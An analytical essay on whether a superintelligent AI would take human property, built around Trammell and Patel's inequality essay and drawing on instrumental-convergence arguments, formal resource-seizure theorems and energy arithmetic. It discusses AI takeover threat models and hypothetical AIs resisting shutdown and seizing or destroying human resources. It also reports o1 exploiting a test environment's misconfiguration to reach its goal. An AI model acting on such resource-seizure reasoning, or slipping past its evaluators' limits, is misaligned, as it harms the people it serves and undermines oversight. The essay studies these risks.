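# Would superior AI take what humans own? Property rights without the power to enforce them

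## What is being claimed, and what does it mean to own something?

A superintelligence is an AI, or a group of AIs, far more capable than humans at nearly every task, including strategy and industry. No one has built one, and writers on AI disagree about what would happen to human property if someone did. Some hold that a superintelligence that did not care about people would take the land, matter and energy they own, because ownership binds only those who can be forced to respect it. Others reply that the AI would gain little by taking these things, or would lose trade, or would weaken the rules that protect its own holdings. The disagreement intensified in the winter of 2025–26 over an essay about inequality.

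In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel revisit Thomas Piketty's thesis that wealth keeps concentrating unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution interrupt it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. As long as machines need workers, a rich family that accumulates machines raises wages and lowers the return on each machine, since a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands. Once robots can do all the work, additional robots stay useful however many there are, and the share of income that goes to owners of capital, historically 20 to 40 percent in developed countries, rises towards 100 percent.

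The essay measures the result with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The coefficient for US income before redistribution is now 0.42, and the highest national figure on record is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. If everyone faced the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same interest and suffered no wealth shocks, Trammell and Patel would expect the coefficient to settle at a very high level, say 0.95. It could keep rising because the rich tend to save more and earn better returns. Patel's blurb for the essay describes the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors controlling all the galaxies.

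Trammell and Patel did not argue that anyone would honour such a title. They set out to explore what follows from Piketty's model in a world where capital drives growth, and one of their conditions is "no wealth shocks", which excludes an AI taking everything. They come closest to a position when they remark that people might use AI to lock in a more stable world, where the shocks that used to reset fortunes could disappear, and guess that the rich will find better ways to constrain their heirs. Both points concern what humans do with human fortunes. The AIs in the essay are themselves capital, which people own and pass down, and Trammell and Patel never consider that this capital might take its owners' property. In the blurb, though, Patel dropped most of the conditions and wrote that full automation will "probably" lead to ever-increasing inequality, which makes the critics' irritation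 easier to understand.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, complained that the essay treated property rights as "inviolable laws of physics". He wrote that a human might as well claim ownership in crayon on an index card and wave the card at the sea. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the remark in *Dos Capital* (2026), his reply to the essay. Mowshowitz counted eight conditions behind the essay's conclusion and marked four as unstated, including that people will respect private property claims indefinitely and at unlimited scale. He said the conclusion obviously follows if all eight are granted, but he objected to granting them. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, found it odd that an AI could become so capable and still obey humans and the property law of 2025.

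Lermen (2026), in *On Owning Galaxies*, put the objection most bluntly, writing that property titles are "entries in government databases" and that people already routinely ignore them. Commenting on that post, the essayist Scott Alexander defended the galaxy scenario as one possibility among many. He wrote that if AI is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended, "obviously nobody gets anything". But he thought an AI that follows its makers' written instructions might well be told to obey national law, in which case money could keep its value.

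So the two camps were partly arguing about different kinds of AI. In Trammell and Patel's scenario, heirs own galaxies because obedient AIs run the galaxies for them. Yudkowsky and Lermen mean an AI that no longer obeys, and Alexander agrees with them about that case. The harder dispute is with people who think that even a disobedient AI might leave human property alone.

### The claim, step by step

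Yudkowsky's line about the sea compresses an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. **The AI wants resources.** Matter, land and energy are instrumental goals, things an agent wants because they help it reach other goals. The premise depends on why an AI that bears humans no ill will would want what they hold.
2. **Humans hold some of those resources.** This is plainly true today. What matters is the amount, because it limits how much an AI would gain by taking what humans hold.
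3. **The AI can take them.** Superior ability makes this likely but leaves open what seizure would cost a much stronger party. Seizure here means taking a resource without the holder's consent and without payment.
4. **Nothing makes taking cost more than it yields.** Most of the replies attack this premise.
5. **So the AI takes them.**

It helps to write premise 4 as an inequality. Let *G* be the AI's gain from seizing the resources, over and above what it could get by peaceful means elsewhere. Let *F* be the cost of the seizure itself in fighting, damage and delay, *P* the punishment it should expect afterwards, *T* the trade with humans and others that it would lose, and *R* the added risk to its own holdings. The AI comes out ahead by seizing if

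*G* > *F* + *P* + *T* + *R*.

Formal title, which is ownership as the law records it, is not a term in this expression. A title can protect its holder only by increasing one of the terms on the right. The question for *P* is whether a title can do this when no one can punish the AI. *T* depends on whether an AI would gain more from trade than from theft, and *R* depends on whether AIs that take human property put their own at risk.

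The size of the human claim matters too. The more the heirs in Trammell and Patel's essay own on paper, the more an AI would gain by ignoring their claims. Lermen asks readers to imagine the AI choosing between keeping the universe and handing it to humans, which makes *G* about as large as it could be. That is fair if shareholders really do claim the galaxies, but much less fair if humans claim only the Earth or their own houses.

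The history of stronger groups meeting weaker owners is evidence on premises 3 and 4 together, because human conquerors faced versions of the same costs. Even if premise 4 is false, humans could still lose their wealth through taxes, votes or bad bargains, without any seizure and with the law still in place.

### Title, control and enforcement

If Ana owns a car, she has a claim on how everyone else behaves towards it. They are supposed to leave it where it is and ask before driving it. The car itself would be physically the same if nobody owned it.

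Suppose Ana parks in the street and a thief drives the car away overnight. The registry still lists her, so she keeps formal title, whether or not she could have defended the car. The thief has physical control, meaning he decides where the car goes. What happens next depends on enforcement, which is whatever makes people worse off for breaking a rule. It includes the police officer who looks for the number plate, the judge, and the dealer who won't buy a car without papers. Because such dealers turn him away, the thief can get only a fraction of the car's price. If the police don't look and the dealers don't ask, he can keep the car or sell it, even though Ana still holds title.

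Critics of the galaxy scenario expect every human owner to end up in Ana's position. One commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* suggested replacing "own" with "legally entitled to", so that people would have to discuss who creates the entitlement and who enforces it. Another objected to the idea that ownership comes down to force alone, citing the economists Harold Demsetz and Mancur Olson to argue that people respect property at least partly to avoid fighting over everything. That motive counts as enforcement in the broad sense used here, since a return to fighting would leave people worse off. It is easiest to see between parties who could hurt each other, and much less obvious where one side would win every fight.

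Much of the wealth in Trammell and Patel's essay is property its owners don't directly control. A homeowner lives in the house, but a shareholder in an AI company has only an entry in a ledger. The shareholder never enters the buildings where the company's machines are kept, and the managers who run them honor the ledger because a court would make them. Once AIs run the machines, the share's value depends on whether the AIs honor the ledger too.

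Ownership is even harder to enforce at a distance. Trammell and Patel think states will struggle to tax capital partly because it may move to international waters or outer space, outside any country's jurisdiction. But the police could not protect it there either. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* considers one remedy, which is to require every probe bound for another star to carry a superintelligent AI that stops the new colony from grabbing space resources that belong to others. Under that plan, a title to a galaxy would be backed by a machine on the spot that is willing and able to defend it. One of the more hopeful commenters under Lermen's post described a similar outcome, in which a small group builds an obedient superintelligence, divides the universe into slices, and has the next generation of AIs guard each slice for its owner. The commenter did not expect this to happen,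 but put the chance at more than 1 percent.

### Which AI?

A misaligned AI could hate people, or it could be fairly fond of them but want something else more. An indifferent AI gives human welfare no weight, positive or negative, and it need not be misaligned. For example, a fund might build an AI purely to maximise returns and get exactly what it asked for. Alexander remarked that nobody gets anything from a misaligned AI, and one reader replied that it depends on how the AI is misaligned.

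The five steps above describe an indifferent AI. If the AI cared even slightly about the people it would be robbing, their loss would add another term to the right-hand side, which might be enough to stop it where *G* was small.

The number of AIs matters as much as their aims. A single dominant AI is one AI, or many copies with one aim, that no rival can check. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a similar definition in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They count any amount of powerful machinery as a "single AI" if it does not seriously compete with itself as it grows, so a million copies working towards the same end are one AI. In a society of AIs, the AIs have different aims and none can overpower all the others.

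Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to predict which of the two would happen. They add that a society of AIs might not last, because the AIs could jointly build one successor to represent their combined goals, or even merge.

For a single dominant AI, *P* and *R* are close to zero. No one is left to punish it or copy its bad example, and the only trade it can lose is trade with humans. The remaining protections for human owners are the resources a seizure would use up, the value of whatever humans can still sell, and any care the AI has for them. In a society of AIs, other AIs could retaliate against a thief, so *P* and *R* might be large. But they would protect humans only if the other AIs treated theft from a human as a reason to distrust the thief. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they would, and so does Lermen.

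### Can an AI own property today?

One of the main replies to the claim assumes that AIs have property of their own to protect, so their current legal status matters. Under US law an AI system is not a legal person and has no rights or duties of its own, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains. Legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to keep it that way. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted theirs between 2022 and 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a statute that excludes artificial intelligence, software and "any type of machine" from the legal meaning of "person", according to a summary on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered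 a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported in September that a Kentucky representative was bringing another.

AIs already had no rights, so these statutes change little for now. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood in the future.

Some of the pending bills explicitly address property. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would not recognise an AI as capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property", and everything an AI generated or managed would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Didonna (2026), in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, described a similar ban on AIs holding title in a Missouri Senate bill. The word "controlling" in the Ohio bill is odd, because a legislature can decide whom the registry lists but can't determine who has physical control just by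 declaring it. An AI that trades an account all day controls it in the everyday sense, whoever's name is on it.

Corporations may offer a way round the exclusion laws. A corporation is already a legal person that can own things, and AI Frontiers notes that these laws leave open whether non-persons may run one. (Ohio's bill would rule this out by barring AIs from serving as officers, directors or managers.) In an op-ed of 4 June 2026, summarised in PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, Argentina's President Javier Milei proposed a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would operate, with human shareholders optional. It could sign contracts and hold assets, but The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) points out that a human would still have to answer for its debts. BusinessDay stressed that the corporation,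 not the AI, would hold title. Argentina's presidency, the Presidencia de la Nación, defended the idea on the ground that legal personality makes it easier to identify the assets behind a risky activity. Congress had yet to approve the bill in mid-June, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Artificial Intelligence and natural stupidity* (2026).

AI personhood also has opponents outside state legislatures. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that granting it would be unjustified and disastrous.

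Of the replies, Guive Assadi's depends most on AIs owning property. He argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs with property would hesitate to seize human property, for fear that theirs might be seized next. In an AXRP interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he added that this would hold even if humans had no work to offer and were pure rentiers, living only on income from property. Assadi is proposing a change in the law, but four US states have now legislated in the opposite direction. An AI in Idaho or Tennessee has no legal title to lose. Unless those states reverse their laws, his argument applies to such an AI only if it holds wealth some other way, through a corporation or through control without legal title.

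## Why would an AI that bears humans no ill will want what they hold?

The best-known answer comes from *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence would neither hate people nor love them, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He imagined an AI with molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. It could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, and would not bother with robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. People would survive only if the goal took account of them.

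The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued at a conference in March 2008 that more space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, and that an agent has no automatic reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. His example in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, is a robot that wants only to win at chess. It resists being unplugged because it then couldn't play, and it breaks into other machines because more computing power would help it play better. Omohundro compared it to a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In a later version of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot also robs banks to pay for chess books and tutors. It prefers to get resources early so that it can use them for longer and keep others from taking them first.

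Omohundro called these tendencies drives in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an urge. He remarked that hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, but people with very different aims do it to stay out of trouble. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he called such tendencies convergent instrumental values, because having them would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He combined this with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we can't assume that a very intelligent AI would give up a silly goal.

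An AI that proves theorems needs computers, which need silicon, electricity and cooling. With more computers, it can search through more proofs. An AI that makes paperclips needs metal, factories and power to run them. Both would want a mountain's raw materials, though they would use them differently. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, once speculated that an AI set to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the job.

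### A universe divided into regions

Minsky's speculation appears in Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, which tries to state the argument mathematically. Their model universe has *n* regions. At each time step, region *i* is in state *sᵢ* and the agent takes action *aᵢ* there. The region's next state depends only on *sᵢ* and *aᵢ*.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions at each step. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there. An action may use up resources, return them, or produce new ones. Returned and new resources join the unused ones in the pool for the next step. Resources can be energy, matter, machines, or techniques. The agent can always do nothing, which uses no resources.

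A utility function, which assigns a number to how much the agent values an outcome, scores each region's final state. The total is the sum:

*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *Uₙ*(*sₙ*).

The agent picks a sequence of actions with the highest total utility among those its resources allow. It is indifferent to region *i* if *Uᵢ* is the same whatever state the region is in. It can then want nothing from the region except resources to use elsewhere.

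Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a course of action in a region that gives back everything the agent puts in and at some point yields something extra. Their example is building solar panels, which take energy to make and later give back more than that. They prove three theorems about an agent that could have a cheap lunch in some region.

1. If the agent is indifferent to the region, and the lunch needs only resources that its best plan leaves idle, then at least one best plan draws new resources from the region.
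2. If those resources would also let it do better elsewhere than it could do without them, then every best plan draws new resources from the region.
3. The second result still holds if the agent cares about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to it.

The proofs are short. An agent can always leave extra resources unused, so having them never reduces what it can do. A plan that gives up useful resources for no reason therefore can't be the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the theorems will look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious.

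Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe the agent as "seizing" resources whenever its pool grows. This covers more than theft, since an agent that buys a sack of wheat from the people in a region also gains new resources from it. The theorems therefore rule out an AI that ignores the human region altogether, but leave open whether it robs the people there or trades with them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares settle this with a further comparison, in which the agent trades only as long as trade brings in more than force.

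### Two regions with numbers

Their own example is a toy model called the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, which means burnt. The agent can permanently burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, and can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible and may give some regions more weight than others.

Suppose an AI and some humans each have a region of six bits. The AI's region, A, starts as 000000, and the AI scores one point for each 1 there. The humans have arranged their region, H, as 101100 because they like it that way. The AI gives H no weight. If it stays out of H, it has to burn its own bits for energy, and the best it can do is burn three and flip the other three, for 3 points. If it burns H instead, it gets six units of energy, flips every bit in A and scores 6. The humans are left with six burned bits,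 XXXXXX, because burning H gave the AI 3 more points, not because it bore them any ill will.

The Bit Universe has no bargaining or resistance, but both are easy to add. Suppose the humans would sell the AI some energy, leaving it two units better off after paying them. Suppose they would also fight a seizure, so the AI would use up part of the energy in winning.

| What the AI does about region H | Net energy from H | Points in region A |
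|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0 | 3 |
| Trades | 2 | 4 |
| Takes it, unresisted | 6 | 6 |
| Takes it, at a cost of 2 units | 4 | 5 |
| Takes it, at a cost of 5 units | 1 | 3 |

With these numbers, the AI prefers trade only if it would lose more than four of the six units to resistance. At exactly four, it has no preference.

If the AI cares a little about H, valuing each 1 in it at 0.1 points, the contents of H can change its utility by at most 0.6 points. It gains 3 points by burning H, so it still burns H, as the third theorem implies. If each 1 in H is worth 2 points, the AI burns some of its own bits instead and uses the energy to turn H into 111111, but the humans wanted 101100. They would keep their pattern only if the AI's utility function valued that pattern, or if H contained nothing the AI could use.

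Could the Earth be a region with nothing worth taking? The physicist Frank Tipler has suggested something close to this, that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would simply leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that plenty elsewhere is not enough. An AI can mine the asteroids and strip the Earth as well, and it will do both if the Earth repays the cost of stripping it. I find no fault in the logic as far as it goes, but it assumes

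 that the AI has machines to spare. The theorems carry the same condition: the cheap lunch may use only resources that the rest of the plan leaves idle. While its machines are scarce, each one that the AI sends to strip the Earth is one it can't send to the asteroids, and the richer site comes first.

### Taking a thing and spoiling it

People could lose the Earth even if the AI wanted nothing on it. *But why would the AI kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how an AI could enclose the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that catches a star's light, and the Earth would freeze. The post also describes a case where the AI does want something on Earth, and could burn the biosphere, including people, as fuel.

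The energy figures in Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that sunlight would be a far more attractive energy source than living things. A square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds on the order of 100 million. Burning all living matter would therefore provide a one-time yield equal to about ten days of sunlight. An AI in a great hurry might still want that energy. According to *But why would the AI kill us*, even a small early boost could let its probes reach galaxies that cosmic expansion would otherwise carry out of range.

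Waste heat could do similar damage. Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, which a planet has to radiate into space. If machines on the ground gave off a tenth as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, a simple radiation balance implies roughly 6 °C of warming. That would take about 600 times the energy people use today, which may not be much for an industry that builds itself. Pollution could also go unchecked, because an indifferent AI would clean up a poisoned river only if the poison interfered with its own goals. Soares gives the example of an AI told to cure cancer that covers the land with robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere.

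The regional model leaves out all of this spillover. What happens in H depends only on what the agent does there, so a factory in A can't foul H's air or shade its fields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that this independence is not entirely realistic. Assuming it makes their result too favourable to humans, because an AI with nothing to gain from H could still ruin it through what it does elsewhere.

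Owning little gives an AI that wants people's possessions less reason to take them, but it doesn't protect people from an AI that does damage as a side effect. Their safety then depends on how much the AI would have to give up to prevent the damage. For sunlight, the amount is tiny. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky puts the Earth's share at less than a billionth of the Sun's output. He expects an indifferent AI to refuse even that, which would leave landowners with legal title to frozen fields.

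An AI might also take people's property to stop them from using it. Humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, and *But why would the AI kill us* treats this as a sufficient reason to get rid of them. An AI with this motive would care most about chip factories and data centres, even if they contained little energy.

### Would a real AI be like the one in the theorems?

Critics have mostly questioned the step from "this would be useful to an AI" to "an AI would do it". *AI prediction case study 5* divides Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI could end up with these drives, and a strong one, that it very likely would. It says his paper gives strong evidence for the weak claim.

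In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) agrees that money would help him with many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's chess robot robs the bank because Omohundro gave it no goal except chess. Thorstad argues that to predict disaster, one has to show that a wide range of AIs would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future, and that the power-seeking theorems don't show this.

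But Thorstad accepts what they imply about an indifferent AI. He writes that we already knew AIs who care "not a fig for humanity" would not treat it well, and he compares this to his own lack of concern for the coffee beans he grinds every morning. He largely agrees with Benson-Tilsen and Soares about what an indifferent AI would do, but disagrees with them about whether to expect such an AI.

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that human designers would choose the weights in the Bit Universe, and would presumably give a large one to the region with humans in it. Resources would then flow towards people. The example above suggests a limit to this, since an AI that cared a great deal about H still overwrote 101100. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think real AIs would go wrong in the same way because human preferences are complicated and independent of the AI's. Thorstad is right that their theorems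 do not establish this. It is a separate claim about how hard it is to give an AI the values its makers intend.

He also finds it strange to imagine that an AI wise enough to overpower humanity would be foolish enough to have values as crude as a count of 1s. Existing systems already reproduce many human moral judgements. The usual reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI could know what people think is wrong and not be moved by it. That shows such an AI is possible, but not that training would produce one.

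Thorstad also suggests some simple fixes. In one, the AI would estimate the probability that humans would judge an act non-catastrophic, and multiply the act's value by the square of that probability. A peaceful plan worth 10 points, with a probability of 0.99, keeps a value of 9.8. A seizure worth 100 points, with a probability of 0.1, falls to 1, so the AI chooses the peaceful plan. But a seizure worth 10,000 points, with the same probability, falls only to 100, and the AI chooses the seizure. This fix therefore fails when the prize is large, which is the case that worries people. His other version avoids this problem by having the AI ignore any act whose probability of being judged non-catastrophic is below a threshold, however large the prize. Both versions work only if an AI strong enough to discard the rule keeps it.

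### When power is worth having

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts much of this criticism but thinks the original idea contains some truth. He uses decision trees instead of regions. Each branch of a tree gives the agent a set of lotteries (lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities) to choose from. An agent has more power when it has a wider range of lotteries available. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance and allows any set of preferences except valuing every outcome equally.

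If one branch offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, such an agent will probably choose the larger branch. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it. Tarsney thinks that gaining money, energy or computing power comes close to this second case, because these resources help with nearly any goal, though he says the comparison requires quite a bit of idealisation.

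Real choices are seldom that simple. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can choose one of two powers. The power to veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The power to promote lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and dreads the fourth prefers the veto, which guarantees a good outcome, whereas promoting gives it a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent among the rest prefers to promote, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. So neither power is greater for every agent. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power could predict what agents with unknown goals would choose.

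Seizing human property would bring an AI more matter and energy, but it would close off whatever the AI could have gained from peaceful relations with people. Knowing that power is generally useful doesn't seem to be enough to predict which the AI would prefer.

The uncertainty shrinks when an agent could gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Most agents in Tarsney's framework would find that tempting, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to try for it. This applies to an AI with a good chance of becoming a single dominant AI. Tarsney thinks the general usefulness of power may help us relatively little in predicting what AIs will do in a society of AIs, where none can hope for anything like absolute power and reaching for more is dangerous. Bostrom expressed a similar reservation in 2012,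 noting that a latecomer may find nothing left to colonise if competitors have already secured the available resources.

### Goals that are small or easily satisfied

A paperclip maximiser never has enough paperclips, but many goals have an end. An AI that wanted to prove one theorem might be expected to stop once it had the proof. Other goals are local, such as looking after a single planet.

Bostrom doubted that limited goals would stop an AI from seeking more resources. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use resources from the rest of the cosmos to build defences for the planet and computers to work out better ways of running it. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might never finish. It could keep counting them, checking that each met the specification, and building more equipment to check again, because each check would still be worth something, though less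 than the last.

His argument about the paperclips depends on his stated condition that the extra resources come at no relevant cost. That is a lot to assume when someone else holds them. Suppose the AI thinks there is one chance in a million that it miscounted. Further checking can then raise its chance of success by at most one in a million. If taking human property to do the checking carries a greater risk that someone destroys the paperclips in the fighting, the AI should leave the property alone. In the earlier inequality, *G* is so small that almost any cost outweighs it.

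An AI with a modest goal, such as keeping the paperclips it already has, has little reason to take resources from humans, but it still has a reason to remove threats. If it thinks people are more likely to melt down its paperclips than to defeat it in a fight, it has a reason to disarm them, though not to strip the planet of resources.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposed building AIs whose demands people could satisfy with few resources, so that the AIs would have less reason to attack. Suppose failed aggression is worth 0 to an AI and successful aggression is worth 1. If cooperation already gives it 0.95, it should attack only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 95 percent. If cooperation gives it 0.01, a 2 percent chance is enough. The proposal helps most while humans can still resist, because an AI that is certain to win would still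 gain more by attacking than by accepting 0.95.

Yudkowsky replies that developers won't settle for unambitious AIs. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered no one, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or a dozen startups would carry on. He argues that an AI that tries a little harder is always a little more profitable, and that companies already advertise AIs that will cure cancer and ageing, which nobody will do without trying hard.

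Yudkowsky thinks that training on hard problems produces persistence whether or not anyone asks for it. His example is o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that evaluators told to break into a computer and retrieve hidden text. A fault in the test kept the target machine from starting. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control program on the machine running the test, and used it to start a new copy of the target with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky compares this to Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn without any feelings about pawns. Someone could write a version that lets its opponent have a few, but it would be more complicated.

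The o1 episode supports part of Omohundro's case. The model used something its evaluators had not meant it to use in order to finish its task, as Omohundro's robot does. But the task was small, and retrieving the text completed it. An AI can work very hard towards a limited goal and still stop when it meets that goal, and a developer can reward the hard work without wanting an AI that never stops.

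Yudkowsky gives two more reasons not to rely on limits. The first is that a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a tireless one to do its work. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly argue that if an AI accepts any plan above a set standard, building a powerful maximiser may well qualify. Yudkowsky's second reason is that if training leaves an AI with a hundred different wants and just one has no limit, the AI will always have some use for more energy.

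If there is a single dominant AI, the outcome depends on whether its wants are limited. A society of AIs could contain thousands of easygoing members and a single insatiable one, which would keep growing unless the others stopped it. Similarly, Yudkowsky observes that not everyone picks up a $20 bill in the street, but somebody will go after a free billion dollars.

Competition among developers also favours AIs that respect property, an effect he gives less attention. A company would call an AI a failure if it robbed customers, and would retrain it. But this pressure acts only on thefts that the developer can detect and correct. An AI that stole only once nobody could correct it would pass every test that an AI with real respect for property would pass.

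## How much would an AI gain by taking what humans hold?

Tipler suggests that a superintelligence would leave people alone because it would have so much else. The Earth makes up about three millionths of the solar system's mass, and almost all of the Sun's light misses it. Machines don't need air or soil, so they could work on asteroids or in open space. If the Earth is such a small part of what an AI could use, then *G*, the gain from taking it, is tiny, and almost any cost of seizure would protect its owners.

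Yudkowsky wrote his essay about the Sun in reply to a version of this argument common among "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion. An AI that enclosed the Sun in collectors would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. The light it gave up would be the same share of the Sun's output as $77.18 is of Arnault's fortune. Arnault won't send you $77.18, even though he would never notice the loss.

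Arnault could give someone $77.18 if he wanted to. Yudkowsky argues that whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants to and very little on his $170 billion, since people with far less money also spend $77 on things they want. Even if Arnault gave his money away at random, $77.18 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are many more things than that to spend $77.18 on.

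The comparison treats sunlight as a gift, although people on Earth already receive the light and would only be asking the AI not to block it. That sounds like a more modest request than asking a stranger for money, and most humans think taking $77 is worse than failing to give it. An indifferent AI has no reason to care about this difference, because giving $77 and declining to take $77 both leave it $77 poorer than it could have been.

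Because space is so large, an AI would give up only a small share of the available resources by protecting what humans hold, which matters a great deal if it has any reason to do so.

### The sum in watts

Yudkowsky's figure is easy to check. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius *R*, about 6.4 million metres, at a distance *d* of about 150 billion metres. By the time sunlight has travelled that far, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². The disc therefore catches

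π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the total, or 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky uses 4.54, and 4.54 ten-billionths of $170 billion is $77.18.

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 174,000 terawatts, reaches the Earth. People currently use about 20 terawatts from all sources. An AI with a whole star would barely miss the Earth's sunlight, but an AI still building its first factories would find it enormous, since it is nearly 9,000 times the energy supply of the present world economy.

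Keeping people alive takes far less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky puts the requirement for all of humanity at 800 gigawatts. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. The same share of Arnault's fortune as of the Sun's output would be less than a twentieth of a cent. The 800 gigawatts is energy in food. Crops turn less than 1 percent of sunlight into food, so people living by farming would need at least a hundred times as much light, which is still less than a thousandth of what the Earth receives.

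Yudkowsky mentions the 800 gigawatts to show that the size of the solar system is irrelevant. An AI that wanted people to live could keep everyone alive on a fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, even if the solar system contained only the Sun and the Earth.

The figures for matter are similar. All living human bodies weigh roughly 400 million tonnes. The buildings, roads and machines that people have made weigh about a trillion tonnes, some 2,500 times as much, and the land they claim weighs far more still. In the AXRP interview, Assadi lists what humans could keep owning in a world where AIs owned themselves: land, ordinary companies, data and computing companies, and even the companies that make AIs. Human bodies make up almost none of this, so Yudkowsky's old line about atoms is a poor guide to what an AI would gain from people. An AI could take practically everything else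 they hold and would lose very little by sparing their bodies.

### A large share that becomes a small one

The sunlight calculation assumes that the AI already has the rest of the Sun's light, but at first it would not. People, companies or governments would own the chips it runs on, the power stations that supply them and the land under both. Until industry leaves the Earth, human property might be most of what there is to take.

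One way to value a share of a growing economy is to ask how long an AI would need to grow the same amount for itself. Suppose that its productive assets double every *T* years, and that humans hold a fraction *f* of all such assets. If the AI takes the human part, it has everything at once. If it doesn't, it has 1 − *f* and must grow until it has as much as the seizure would have given it. That takes a time *t* for which 2^(*t*/*T*) = 1/(1 − *f*), so

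*t* = *T* × log₂(1/(1 − *f*)).

If the doubling time *T* is one year, a share of 1 percent is worth about five days of growth, 10 percent about eight weeks, and half exactly one year. If the economy doubles every 20 years, roughly as the world economy does now, 10 percent is worth about three years. Fast growth makes other people's property less worth taking, because the AI could soon build its own.

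Suppose humans start with 90 units of productive assets and an AI starts with 10. The AI's assets double every year, while the humans' assets stay at 90.

| Years from the start | AI's assets | Human share of the total | Growth time the AI would gain by taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% | 3.3 years |
| 5 | 320 | 22% | 4.3 months |
| 10 | 10,240 | 0.9% | 4.6 days |
| 20 | about 10.5 million | 0.0009% | 6.5 minutes |

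After 20 years, the same 90 units are worth a few minutes' growth, and an AI could easily lose more than that by planning the theft. The danger in this example is concentrated in the early years, when the AI has the most to gain but humans would also be best able to punish it for trying.

The formula somewhat overstates the gain from seizure because it assumes that the AI gets the assets undamaged and can use them as well as its own. A chip factory might come close to meeting that assumption, but a street of family houses would be of little use to an industrial economy except as a building site. But a few scarce items could be worth much more than their share of the total suggests. If an AI had plenty of robots and not enough electricity, a power station would speed up everything else it was doing.

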